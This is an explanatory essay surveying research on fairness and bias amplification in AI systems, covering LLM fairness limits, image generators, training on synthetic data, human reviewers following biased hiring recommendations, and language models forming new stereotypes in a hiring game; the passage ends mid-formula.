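COMPAS has one job, but people use the same language model to edit emails, screen applicants and ask about their health. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that developers cannot make such a model fair in general, even by a single standard. ("LLM" stands for "large language model".)

Some of their objections concern the training data. Text refers to people's traits everywhere, so removing them is harder than deleting the column for sex from a bank's data, and even that deletion leaves proxies. In one of their examples, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" hides her origin, but also the hint that she visited Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Language models can also guess traits that people never state, for instance from their Reddit posts.

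A more serious difficulty is that different uses need different standards. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. If developers removed information about sex from a model used for both purposes to make its lending decisions fairer, they could make its medical advice worse. Populations also differ, so the program in the example above would have equal false positive rates only in a city where groups A and B had the same base rate. A court can check its risk tool on local defendants, but the developer of a chatbot has no single population to check it on.

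The number of cases grows quickly. Five protected traits can combine in 31 ways, so a developer checking every combination for 20 uses in 10 countries would have to test 6,200 cases.

Combining fair programs can also produce an unfair system. Suppose a company requires applicants to get through two screening programs, each of which passes half the men and half the women. If both programs pass the same men but different women, half the men get through and none of the women do. Anthis and colleagues note that many AI products use one model's output as another's input, so separate tests of each model would miss this problem.

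This is an argument about what is feasible, not a proof. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks for general-purpose systems might avoid the difficulties. They also say fairness on a particular task is worth pursuing, and they recommend evaluations designed for specific contexts.

Their argument is much weaker when the task is bounded. Suppose the engineering company uses a language model only to score job applications in one country. It knows what the scores are for, roughly who applies and which traits the law protects. It can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the scores. If the scores differ, it can hide the names from the model, change the instructions or adjust how it uses the scores, and test again. None of these fixes changes the model's parameters, so they don't affect a doctor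 who uses the same model. But the company should repeat the test when it updates the model, adds another program to the process or starts hiring in another country.

A public chatbot is harder to test because its developer can't list everything people will ask. Anthis and colleagues suggest that developers share data on how people use their models, and that AI systems help write and grade the tests. They warn that a model that enforces fairness could reinforce its own blind spots. They also think models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to apply whatever standard suits the context.

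### Meeting one standard

Developers can often meet one standard if they accept the drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they can equalise error rates by using a different threshold for each group. In hiring, that might mean interviewing men who score above 70 and women who score above 65. If a man and a woman both scored 67, only the woman would get an interview. Some people would consider that unfair, and it might count as disparate treatment under US law.

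Requiring equal error rates can also increase the total number of errors. Suppose the best possible program is wrong about 20% of one group and 10% of another, because the available information predicts the second group's outcomes better. Than proves that equal error rates require an error rate of at least 20% in both groups. If the groups are the same size, the overall error rate rises from 15% to at least 20%, and decisions about the first group become no more accurate. Than's limit depends on the information available, so it may be better to collect more useful data about the first group than to make the program worse for the second.

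Matsui Smola and Smola found the same pattern in three datasets on income and reoffending. They calculated the most informative decisions possible with equal error rates across groups. For the group that was harder to predict, these decisions were as informative as the best ones without that requirement, so only the decisions about the group that was easier to predict became less informative.

Developers should also check more than one measure of fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies that report only one can hide the trade-offs. It cites a hiring study in which rebalanced data seemed to produce parity, but audit data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

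The right fairness standard depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, because people the test misses don't get one. When a court decides whether to detain someone, a false positive means locking up a person who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates matter more. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs calibrated scores, so that the same score means the same risk for everyone.

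The no-free-lunch theorems rule out learning without assumptions, and the fairness theorems rule out meeting certain fairness standards at the same time when base rates differ between groups. If Anthis and colleagues are right, developers also can't guarantee that a general-purpose model will be fair in every use. None of these results prevents a company from giving the same score to two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

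## How training can enlarge an imbalance in the data

A model can show more bias than the data it learned from, even though training rewards it for matching that data. Researchers call this bias amplification and measure it by comparing a group imbalance in the model's outputs with the imbalance in its training data. The simplest cause is that a model often has to give one answer when the evidence is consistent with two.

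### Always choosing the likelier answer

Suppose women are 67% of the people in a program's training photos of cooking, and the program must classify the cook in a new photo as a man or a woman. If the photo gives no other clue, the program should estimate a 67% probability that the cook is a woman, the same as in the data. But if it then chooses the more likely answer, it will label the cook a woman every time. If it chose at random according to its probabilities, it would do so 67% of the time.

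A program that always labels the cook a woman is right for 67% of the photos. One that labels cooks at random, choosing "woman" 67% of the time and "man" 33% of the time, is right for 0.67² + 0.33², or about 56%. A developer who cares only about accuracy will therefore choose the first program, which never identifies a cook as a man.

Better clues reduce the amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for the most accurate classifier when the clues follow bell curves. Suppose the program has one measurement from each photo, and the averages for men and women differ by half a standard deviation. By this formula, the most accurate rule labels 93% of the cooks as women. It labels 79% as women if the averages differ by one standard deviation, and 70% if they differ by two. Any rule that lowered these figures to 67% would make more mistakes.

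A similar pattern appeared in real data. In a dataset on drug consumption, 78% had the more common label, but a simple classifier gave that label to about 90% of the people in the dataset.

In the cooking example, the program's probabilities are accurate, and it amplifies the imbalance only when it turns them into answers. The cut-off in the postcode example similarly turned a modest racial gap in scores into a much larger one in interviews.

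### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the first measure of bias amplification. They trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photos labeled by activity and by who is doing it, after narrowing it to 212 activities and about 60,000 photos. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photos but 16% of the cooks in the model's labels for new photos.

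The bias score for an activity and a gender is that gender's share of the people doing the activity. Amplification is the score in the model's predictions minus the score in the training data, calculated for every pair that scores above 0.5 in the training data and averaged over all activities. Cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17.

The average increase in imbalance was 0.05, and it was 0.072 for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples. But only 46% of the activities became more imbalanced, and in the rest the imbalance stayed the same or shrank.

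Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions for all the test photos together, to keep each activity's ratio close to the one in the training data. This cut the average amplification by about 40%, while accuracy on this difficult task fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%.

They repeated the test on COCO, a collection of photos of everyday objects, and found an average amplification of 0.04. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed those predictions and showed that the measure could record an increase in bias as a decrease. Men were 56% of the people in photos with ovens but about 71% of the people in the whole collection, so ovens were associated with women. The measure instead treated ovens as associated with men, because men were the majority in the oven photos. The model's predictions lowered men's share of those photos by 10 percentage points, which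 strengthened the association with women, but the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

The measure also did not distinguish between two kinds of error. Men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model could have predicted keyboards too often in photos of men, or predicted "man" too often for people with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the photos of men, although 0.32% contained one. But it labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men, when only 70% were. The error was therefore in predicting gender, and a developer could remove it by having the model output "person" instead.

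Their own measure keeps the two errors apart. For a group *a* and a task *t*, such as recognising that someone is painting, they calculate

Δ = P(model says *t* | *a*) − P(*t* is true | *a*).

The measure adds Δ if the group and the task occur together more often than chance in the data, subtracts it if they occur together less often, and averages the results over groups and tasks. Suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men in the data are painting. If the model labels 36 of the women and 4 of the men as painting, the proportion painting rises from 75% to 90% among women and falls from 25% to 10% among men. Both changes strengthen the existing association, so the amplification is 0.15. A second version of the measure swaps group and task to show how the activity affects predictions of gender.

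Much of the original COCO result depended on the model's cut-off for labelling a person as a man. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the totals matched, the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more complicated adjustment had reduced it only to 0.021.

Neither measure works well on balanced data. If half of the women and half of the men in the data are painting, and the model predicts painting for 60% of the women and 40% of the men, both measures give zero. *DPA* (2024) concludes that no earlier measure could capture both increases and decreases in bias on a balanced dataset while separating the two directions, and proposes a replacement.

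### When the group is easier to recognise than the task

The cut-off can turn accurate probabilities into imbalanced answers, but a model can also learn to rely too heavily on group membership. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, investigated when this happens, using Wang and Russakovsky's measure. They took collections of small pictures, split the types of object at random into two classes, and trained neural networks to tell the classes apart. They also created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. In one experiment, they inverted 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other. A network could then use inversion as a shortcut for guessing the class, even though it had nothing to do with what a picture showed.

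When inversion was partly correlated with class, the networks consistently amplified the link, and a stronger link generally led to more amplification. There was no bias to amplify when inversion was unrelated to class, and no room for amplification when it matched the class perfectly.

The networks amplified bias most early in training. They quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the link and got most of the others wrong. Hall and colleagues think this is because inversion is easy to spot, so relying on it is the fastest way to reduce errors. But inversion gives the wrong answer for a fifth of the pictures, so the networks gradually learned to recognise the objects. Their accuracy rose, and the amplification fell before increasing slightly near the end of training.

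To test this explanation, they swapped the roles, so that the network classified pictures as inverted or not and the object determined the group. Early in training, the networks now showed less bias than the data. In another experiment, they overlaid two photos, one showing the class and the other the group. The networks reduced the bias when the group photo was faint and amplified it when the group photo was much clearer than the class photo.

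Amplification also varied with the size of the network. It was greatest in very small networks, probably because they could learn only the easy shortcut. It was lower in medium-sized networks but rose again in the largest. Hall and colleagues suggest that the largest networks had enough capacity to learn the objects and still use inversion to become more confident. A network is overconfident when it is right less often than its probabilities imply. As overconfidence rose, amplification rose among the larger networks and fell among the smaller ones.

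More training data reduced amplification once the dataset was large enough. Very small datasets also produced little amplification, apparently because the networks memorised chance details of the sample and did not learn the link.

Developers can therefore reduce amplification by adjusting a model's size and training, though they need to know people's group membership to check the result. They may also lose some accuracy. When Hall and colleagues varied the penalty on large parameters, amplification was lowest at a value nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy.

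These experiments used artificial groups and only two classes, so their results may not apply to language models. They still suggest a reason to worry about hiring, where an applicant's sex is often obvious from their name but their ability is much harder to judge.

### Why training fits the majority first

Group size can have a similar effect to an easy shortcut. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues explain why mathematically in *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025). Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The error is the sum of the majority's error and the minority's, so if 97% of the examples come from the majority, its error usually dominates the sum and determines the direction of nearly every step.

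Bachoc and colleagues call a model that fits only the majority "stereotypical" and one that fits all the data "representative". They prove that, when the minority's part of the error is small enough and some technical conditions hold, each representative solution is within 4τ/δ of a stereotypical one. τ limits how much the minority affects the slope and curvature of the total error, and δ is the minimum curvature of the majority's error near its own solutions. A smaller minority therefore usually means a smaller distance, but training can still take a long time to get from the stereotypical solution to the representative one.

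The simplest example has a single parameter *x*. The majority's error is *x*²/2, which is lowest at *x* = 0. The minority's error is 0.01(*x* − 1)²/2, which is lowest at *x* = 1 but counts for a hundredth as much. The total error is lowest at about *x* = 0.0099. If training starts at *x* = −2 and each step moves *x* downhill by 0.01 times the slope, it takes about 520 steps to reach 0, the majority's best value. It then takes about 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance of 0.0099, because the slope flattens near the minimum and the steps become tiny.

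In a real network, even a small distance between two solutions can take a lot of training to cross. Bachoc and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which the minority made up about 3% of the examples. The stereotypical and representative solutions differed by only 0.6% of the size of the parameters, but moving from one to the other took 469 passes through the data.

They also trained a network to predict income from US census records in which women with high incomes made up 3% of the examples. Reaching 90% accuracy for these women took 416% longer than reaching 90% accuracy overall. If overall accuracy reached 90% after 10 passes through the data, accuracy for these women would reach it after about 52. A developer who stopped training after 10 passes would have a model that too often labelled these women as low earners, even though the records showed their incomes correctly.

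In a test with ten types of image, cutting one type to 1% of its original number caused delays of 145% to 450%. The delays tended to be shorter in larger networks, and there was no delay when 80% of that type's images were kept. These figures mainly measure how well a model fits its training examples, not how it treats new people. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but warn that large models can also pick up misleading correlations.

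### Amplification from balanced data

Leino and colleagues showed that a classifier can favour one label even when both are equally common in its training data. Suppose a classifier has one strong clue for each of two labels, plus hundreds of weak clues that all point to the first label. With unlimited data, it would learn how little weight each weak clue deserves. With few examples, gradient descent gives the weak clues too much weight, and their combined effect makes the classifier choose the first label too often.

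In simulations, this effect grew with the number of weak clues and shrank with more training data. Developers can remove it without losing accuracy, unlike the amplification that comes from always choosing the more likely answer. Leino and colleagues did so by deleting weak clues that had too much influence. In a network that labelled photos of celebrities as "attractive" or not, deleting these clues removed 95% of the excess.

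Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cissé studied a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Black and white people appeared about equally often in ImageNet's basketball photos, but among the photos that the model classified as basketball, 78% contained Black people and 44% contained white people. The figures add up to more than 100% because some photos contain both.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analysed a simple type of model mathematically and found that bias could be amplified or reduced when groups were equal in size. They define amplification differently, as a larger gap in prediction error between two groups when one model learns from both than when each group has its own model. In one set of calculations, a shared model generally widened the gap if it had more parameters than training examples and narrowed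 it if it had fewer.

A shared model can narrow the gap between groups because data from one group can improve its performance on the other. Subramonian and colleagues trained networks to recognise red and green digits after giving wrong labels to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for each colour had very different error rates, but a shared network did about equally well on both. It had apparently learned to read the green digits from the red ones, which had more accurate labels.

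### The paradox in image generators

The best-known challenge to the idea that models amplify bias comes from research on image generators. Stable Diffusion, a widely used one, learned from a public collection of captioned web images called LAION, so researchers can compare its pictures with its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) made this comparison for 62 occupations in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. They then used software to classify the faces as male or female.

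If *T* is the percentage of women in the training images and *G* the percentage in the generated ones, they define amplification as

|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|.

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated images, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average amplification across occupations was 12.57 points, excluding occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other.

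But the prompts contained no gender words, while many of the captions did. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. Among images of engineers, 40% of those whose captions contained a gender word showed women, compared with only 10% of the rest. The fairer comparison is with the images whose captions, like the prompts, had no gender words, and the model's output matched that 10% exactly.

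The same word could also have different meanings in captions and prompts. In training captions, "president" could refer to the head of a company or local association, while the generator usually drew a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore selected the captions closest in wording to the prompts, then used the training captions as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
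|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words as prompts | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 is probably too favourable, because many of those captions stated the person's gender and the model nearly always followed them. The figure of 2.05, for captions without gender words, is more informative. It means about five-sixths of the apparent amplification came from the mismatch.

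Even with similar captions and no gender words, some amplification remained, and it depended on the prompt's wording: 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues could not explain all of the remaining amplification.

The cause of the imbalance affects the remedy, even though someone who asks for an engineer gets a man nine times out of ten either way. If the model mostly copies what it learned from images whose captions resemble users' prompts, changing those images and captions may help more than changing how the model learns. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use.

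### Settings that change bias after training

Some of the remaining amplification may arise when the model generates a picture. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Users can often set a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the picture has to fit the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, show how this can increase bias. With guidance scale *w*, the model aims to produce each picture with a probability proportional to

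P(picture) × P(prompt | picture)^*w*.

Suppose half of all pictures of people show men, and the prompt "engineer" is three times as probable for any picture of a man as for any picture of a woman. At *w* = 1, men and women appear in a ratio of 3 to 1, so 75% of the engineers are men. The user can increase this bias without any further training by raising *w*. At *w* = 2 the ratio is 9 to 1, or 90% men, and at *w* = 3 it is 27 to 1, or 96%.

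Kim and colleagues found that the proportions drifted even in debiased models, because developers had debiased them at a single guidance scale. Kim and colleagues' method changes only the guidance and keeps the proportions steadier. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, also found that the same trained model could amplify or reduce the bias in its data, depending on settings such as the guidance scale and how much noise it adds during generation.

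### When to expect amplification

Whether a model amplifies bias also depends on what its outputs are compared with. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on pronouns and occupations, and compared the same outputs with three baselines. Amplification was 0.137 compared with equal use of "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.125 compared with US labour statistics.

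Many reports of amplification compare models' output with workforce statistics rather than with the training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that four versions of Stable Diffusion underrepresented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points across 20 occupations. Women are 48% of scientists in the US statistics but 1–18% of the scientists in the generated pictures. This serious distortion does not show that training enlarged an imbalance, because the training images may already have shown few women scientists.

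*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found something that seems to conflict with this result. In occupations where most workers are women, Stable Diffusion reduced the imbalance more often than it amplified it. Both results could come from a generator that shows too many men in most jobs, which would widen the gap in engineering and narrow it in nursing.

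Amplification is most likely when a system must give one answer based on weak evidence, and when group membership is easier to detect than what the system is supposed to assess. A hiring program that is given applicants' names but little information about their work meets both conditions. The risk is greater if its developers stop training once overall accuracy looks good. A program that makes no errors cannot amplify the imbalance in its data, but it can still copy past discrimination. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, despite its large racial gap in false positive rates.

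A reported amplification may be an artefact if the researchers used workforce statistics as the baseline, or if their prompts differed from the training captions. It may also be due to chance, because equally accurate models can differ widely in bias between training runs. Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent papers on fairness gave no margin of error for a fairness measure.

Much less is known about language models. *Position* (2026) argues that each stage of their training could amplify, preserve or reduce bias, and that researchers have not measured the connection between data and outputs across all the stages. A model's outputs can even shift in the opposite direction from its data, as when OLMo 3 wrote about women more often after fine-tuning on data that mostly described men. According to *Position*, developers can't make a certain percentage of a model's characters women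 just by putting that percentage in the training data, and no known training method achieves it.

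## How a system's outputs shape later data and human judgement

Bias can build up if later models or people learn from a model's outputs. Developers train language models on web pages, some of which now contain text that earlier models wrote. A hiring program's recommendations can end up in the records that the company uses to train the program's replacement.

### Models trained on their own text

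Suppose men are 60% of the engineers in a collection of biographies. A model trained on these biographies writes new ones in which men are a slightly larger share of the engineers, and the next model learns from those. The log-odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio of men to women, start at ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If each round multiplied the log-odds by an illustrative 1.2, men's share would be 62% after one round, 73% after five and 92% after ten.

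Fresh human data would slow this down or stop it. If half of each round's training data were new human biographies, 60% of them about men, men's share would settle near 62% in the training data and near 65% in the model's own biographies. If only a tenth were fresh, men's share of the training data would climb to about 90%. The figure of 1.2 is invented. With any positive figure below 1, the imbalance would shrink.

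In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with about half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then had the model write synthetic biographies, trained it on those and repeated the process for five rounds. In one version of the experiment, the model continued real biographies from their first 30 words or word fragments. In the other, it read three real biographies from a profession and wrote a new one.

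To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and had it choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. If it recognised 90% of male surgeons but only 80% of female surgeons, the gap would be 10 points. They combined the gaps for all the professions into one score.

They also used two existing tests of gender bias. SoFA measures how much the probability a model assigns to a stereotyped statement changes with the gender it mentions. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than a nearly identical one, so a score of 50% means no preference. To check whether the model was getting worse overall, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

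| Measure | Before synthetic data | Continued biographies, round 1 | Continued biographies, round 5 | New biographies, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap in recognising professions | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| SoFA bias score | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| CrowS-Pairs, stereotyped sentence preferred | 57.8% | 61.3% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| MMLU, correct answers | 42.1% | 42.0% | 32.1% | 24.6% |

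Proskurina and colleagues call it "fairness collapse" when bias grows before a model's general abilities clearly decline. The first round fits, since the gap widened while the MMLU score barely changed. The model also became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, so training strengthened existing associations and did not just add random errors.

But some measures did not get steadily worse. The CrowS-Pairs result for continued biographies ended below its starting point. With new biographies, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost back to where it started. This probably doesn't mean the model had become fairer, because by then it did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%.

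Stronger evidence comes from runs that restarted from an earlier version of the model each round instead of continuing to train the latest one. With new biographies, accuracy at recognising professions rose slightly, to 82%, and the MMLU score fell only to 37%, but the gap still grew from 13.2 to 18.9. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly mitigates fairness collapse, but this held only for continued biographies, where the final gap was 17.9 instead of 19.4.

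These results come from one small model and one set of biographies, and the published scores do not include margins of error. The gap had already grown from 10.3 to 13.2 when the model was trained on the human biographies, so synthetic text was not the only cause.

The experiments did not test the illustration's remedy of adding complete human biographies every round. Proskurina and colleagues cite research showing that enough human data can prevent or weaken model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that comes from repeated training on model output. Human data may limit bias too, but not every form of it is enough. In the first version, the gap grew even though human-written openings made up nearly half of the average biography.

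### People who learn from a biased model

People can also pick up a model's bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers labelled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

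The classifier enlarged the bias because people's answers were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time.

New participants then did the same task with the classifier. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could change theirs. Their first answers were "sad" 50% of the time before they started working with the classifier, and 61% of the time by the last of six blocks of trials. They had learned the classifier's bias rather than copied its answers, because they gave these first answers before seeing its answer for the same faces.

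Another group saw answers from people instead, and their bias did not grow significantly. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the classifier, but in only 11% of disagreements with a person. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot presented the classifier's answers as a person's, and people's answers as an AI's. In both cases, participants answered "sad" about 55% of the time in the last block. Both the classifier's stronger bias and the belief that it was an AI therefore contributed to the growth in participants' bias.

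Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop. They showed bias passing from people to a classifier and from the classifier to other people, but did not train a second classifier on the new participants' answers. It is therefore unknown how much the bias would grow over repeated cycles. It is also unknown how long the bias lasts in people.

The same kind of learning can make people more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one gave estimates that were about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors. With the correct algorithm, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their estimates rose by about 2 points. These effects were about equally large relative to where people started,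 but participants thought the correct algorithm had influenced them more. People may therefore not notice when they are picking up a bias.

The experiments with faces and dots did not involve social groups, so the researchers also tested pictures from Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men, although only 44% of US financial managers are men of any race. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these pictures for 1.5 seconds each. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

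A model can also weaken a stereotype, as Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) found in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. In four experiments with 782 people, they used character descriptions from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to influence first impressions of others. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes increased people's stereotyping above its starting level. Recommendations that went against them eliminated the bias and then reversed it.

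Recommendations that challenged stereotypes were less powerful than the other kind because their influence spread less well. They worked better when GPT-3.5 explained them.

### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

Employers often rely on human reviewers to catch an AI's mistakes. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, surveys show that 80% of organisations that use AI in hiring don't reject applicants without human review. Human review would be a good safeguard if reviewers judged applicants independently of the AI.

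*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people. In each of 1,526 scenarios, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. All the candidates were men, and the researchers had matched their work histories for quality. The candidates' names and club memberships signalled whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

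Some participants received recommendations from a simulated AI with a moderate bias, which the researchers based on how real language models had ranked résumés. When white and Black candidates competed for high-status jobs, for example, this AI favoured the white candidate about 84% of the time. A severely biased AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs and only non-white candidates for low-status ones. Other versions reversed these preferences.

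Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or even-handed ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. They did so even when the recommendations favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, so they were not simply using the AI as an excuse to act on a common stereotype.

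According to the trade news site HR Dive, Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said people went along with the AI unless its bias was obvious. But the figure of about 90% comes from the severely biased AI, which never recommended anyone from the other group, so even obvious bias did not protect candidates much.

How the AI affected participants depended on their opinion of its recommendations, but not on their own implicit biases. Even people who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant sometimes followed them. Taking an Implicit Association Test before the task could make participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. Wilson and colleagues therefore suggest that training and system design could limit the AI's influence, though a 13% increase is small compared with the shift the AI caused.

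The engineering company from earlier could create a feedback loop without noticing. Its AI recommends men, reviewers mostly agree, and the company records the results as human decisions. If it trains the next program on those decisions, the old program's preference will look like the judgement of experienced staff. The effect could spread if many employers use the same vendor.

Having reviewers decide before they see the recommendation would stop them from copying it, but they might still become more biased over time, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did even though they answered first. The company could instead hide the recommendations from some reviewers. Comparing their decisions with everyone else's would show how much the AI was influencing the others. Their decisions could also supply cleaner data for the next program, provided those reviewers were not biased themselves.

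### Stereotypes that models form from experience

A language model can pass on existing biases, but it can also form a new stereotype from the results of its own decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), at Princeton and the University of Chicago, show this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game that psychologists designed to study people.

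The player is a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one job opens and one person from each group applies. The player picks someone, learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if it did. The jobs fall into four types, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as examples. The player doesn't know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

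Wu and colleagues measure how strongly the player sorts groups into different jobs with a stratification index. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a group's hires that are in job type *i*, the group's score is

2 + Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The index is the average over groups and games. It is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four job types, and 2 if each group gets only one type. A group with seven hires in one type and one in each of the others scores 0.64. Random choices give about 0.25, because so few hires rarely divide evenly.

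On Wu and colleagues' test of the tendency to form new stereotypes, people scored 0.84 and the leading models averaged 1.39. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without reasoning first, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but within each model family, newer and larger versions scored higher than their predecessors. Newer models do better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias in single answers, so a developer who used only BBQ could conclude that a model had become fairer when it had become more likely to form new stereotypes.

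The models did not get these stereotypes from their training data. When Wu and colleagues had them fill only one job, with no earlier results to learn from, they sorted applicants by group no more than random choice would. Which group ended up in which jobs also varied from game to game, about as much as it did with human players. When the researchers instead used white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and jobs stereotypically associated with those groups, two models sorted applicants about as strongly as before, but the pattern was much more consistent between games. Here, the models seemed mostly to reproduce associations they already had.

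The model formed new stereotypes because it explored too little. Anyone who makes repeated choices has to balance exploring (trying options to learn about them) against exploiting (repeating what has worked). Suppose the model hires a Tufa doctor first. The hire will probably succeed, so the model picks a Tufa for the next similar job, with the same likely result. It never gets evidence that an Aima doctor would have done equally well. If its first Weki lawyer happens to fail, it may stop hiring Weki lawyers and never get the evidence that would correct the impression. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths argued in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (2022) that people can form false stereotypes in this way.

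Any sequence of choices earns 36 points on average, so treating the groups unevenly does not lower the model's expected score. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models may treat the groups less evenly because they draw firmer conclusions from past results.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect real differences between groups. In this test, each group had a 90% chance of success in one type of job and between 75% and 85% in the others. After 40 rounds, the models named the best group for a job 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds did not help. Wu and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, but the task was also very hard, because 40 hires spread evenly would give only two or three results for each combination of group and job type, too few to tell 90% from 85%.

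Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, found something similar when several AI agents worked together. The agents were identified by number, and each had an 80% chance of success at every task. They did tasks, discussed the results and then judged which roles suited each of their colleagues. In individual runs, they came to associate particular agents with particular roles, but these associations nearly averaged out across runs. The associations were stronger when an AI boss assigned tasks based on past results than when tasks were assigned randomly, with average scores of about 0.9 and 0.7 on the researchers' index. Because the agents did not belong to groups, this is closer to stereotyping an individual colleague than to prejudice against a group.

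### Getting a model to explore

Wu and colleagues tried making the models' answers more random by raising the temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely. Only one of the four models they tested improved significantly, and it still sorted the groups more than people did. Having models reason before they answered usually helped a little.

When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success from 90% to 10%, the more frequent failures made the models explore more, and most models sorted the groups less. Much of this improvement disappeared with more realistic chances, which varied from 6% to 87% depending on the job. GPT-4o scored 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without it.

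Relevant information about individuals also helped. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. Some models still sorted by group with the extra information.

Telling the model to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, was less effective than paying it for variety. In the most successful version, the mayor added a bonus to each hire of

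1/(1 + *n*),

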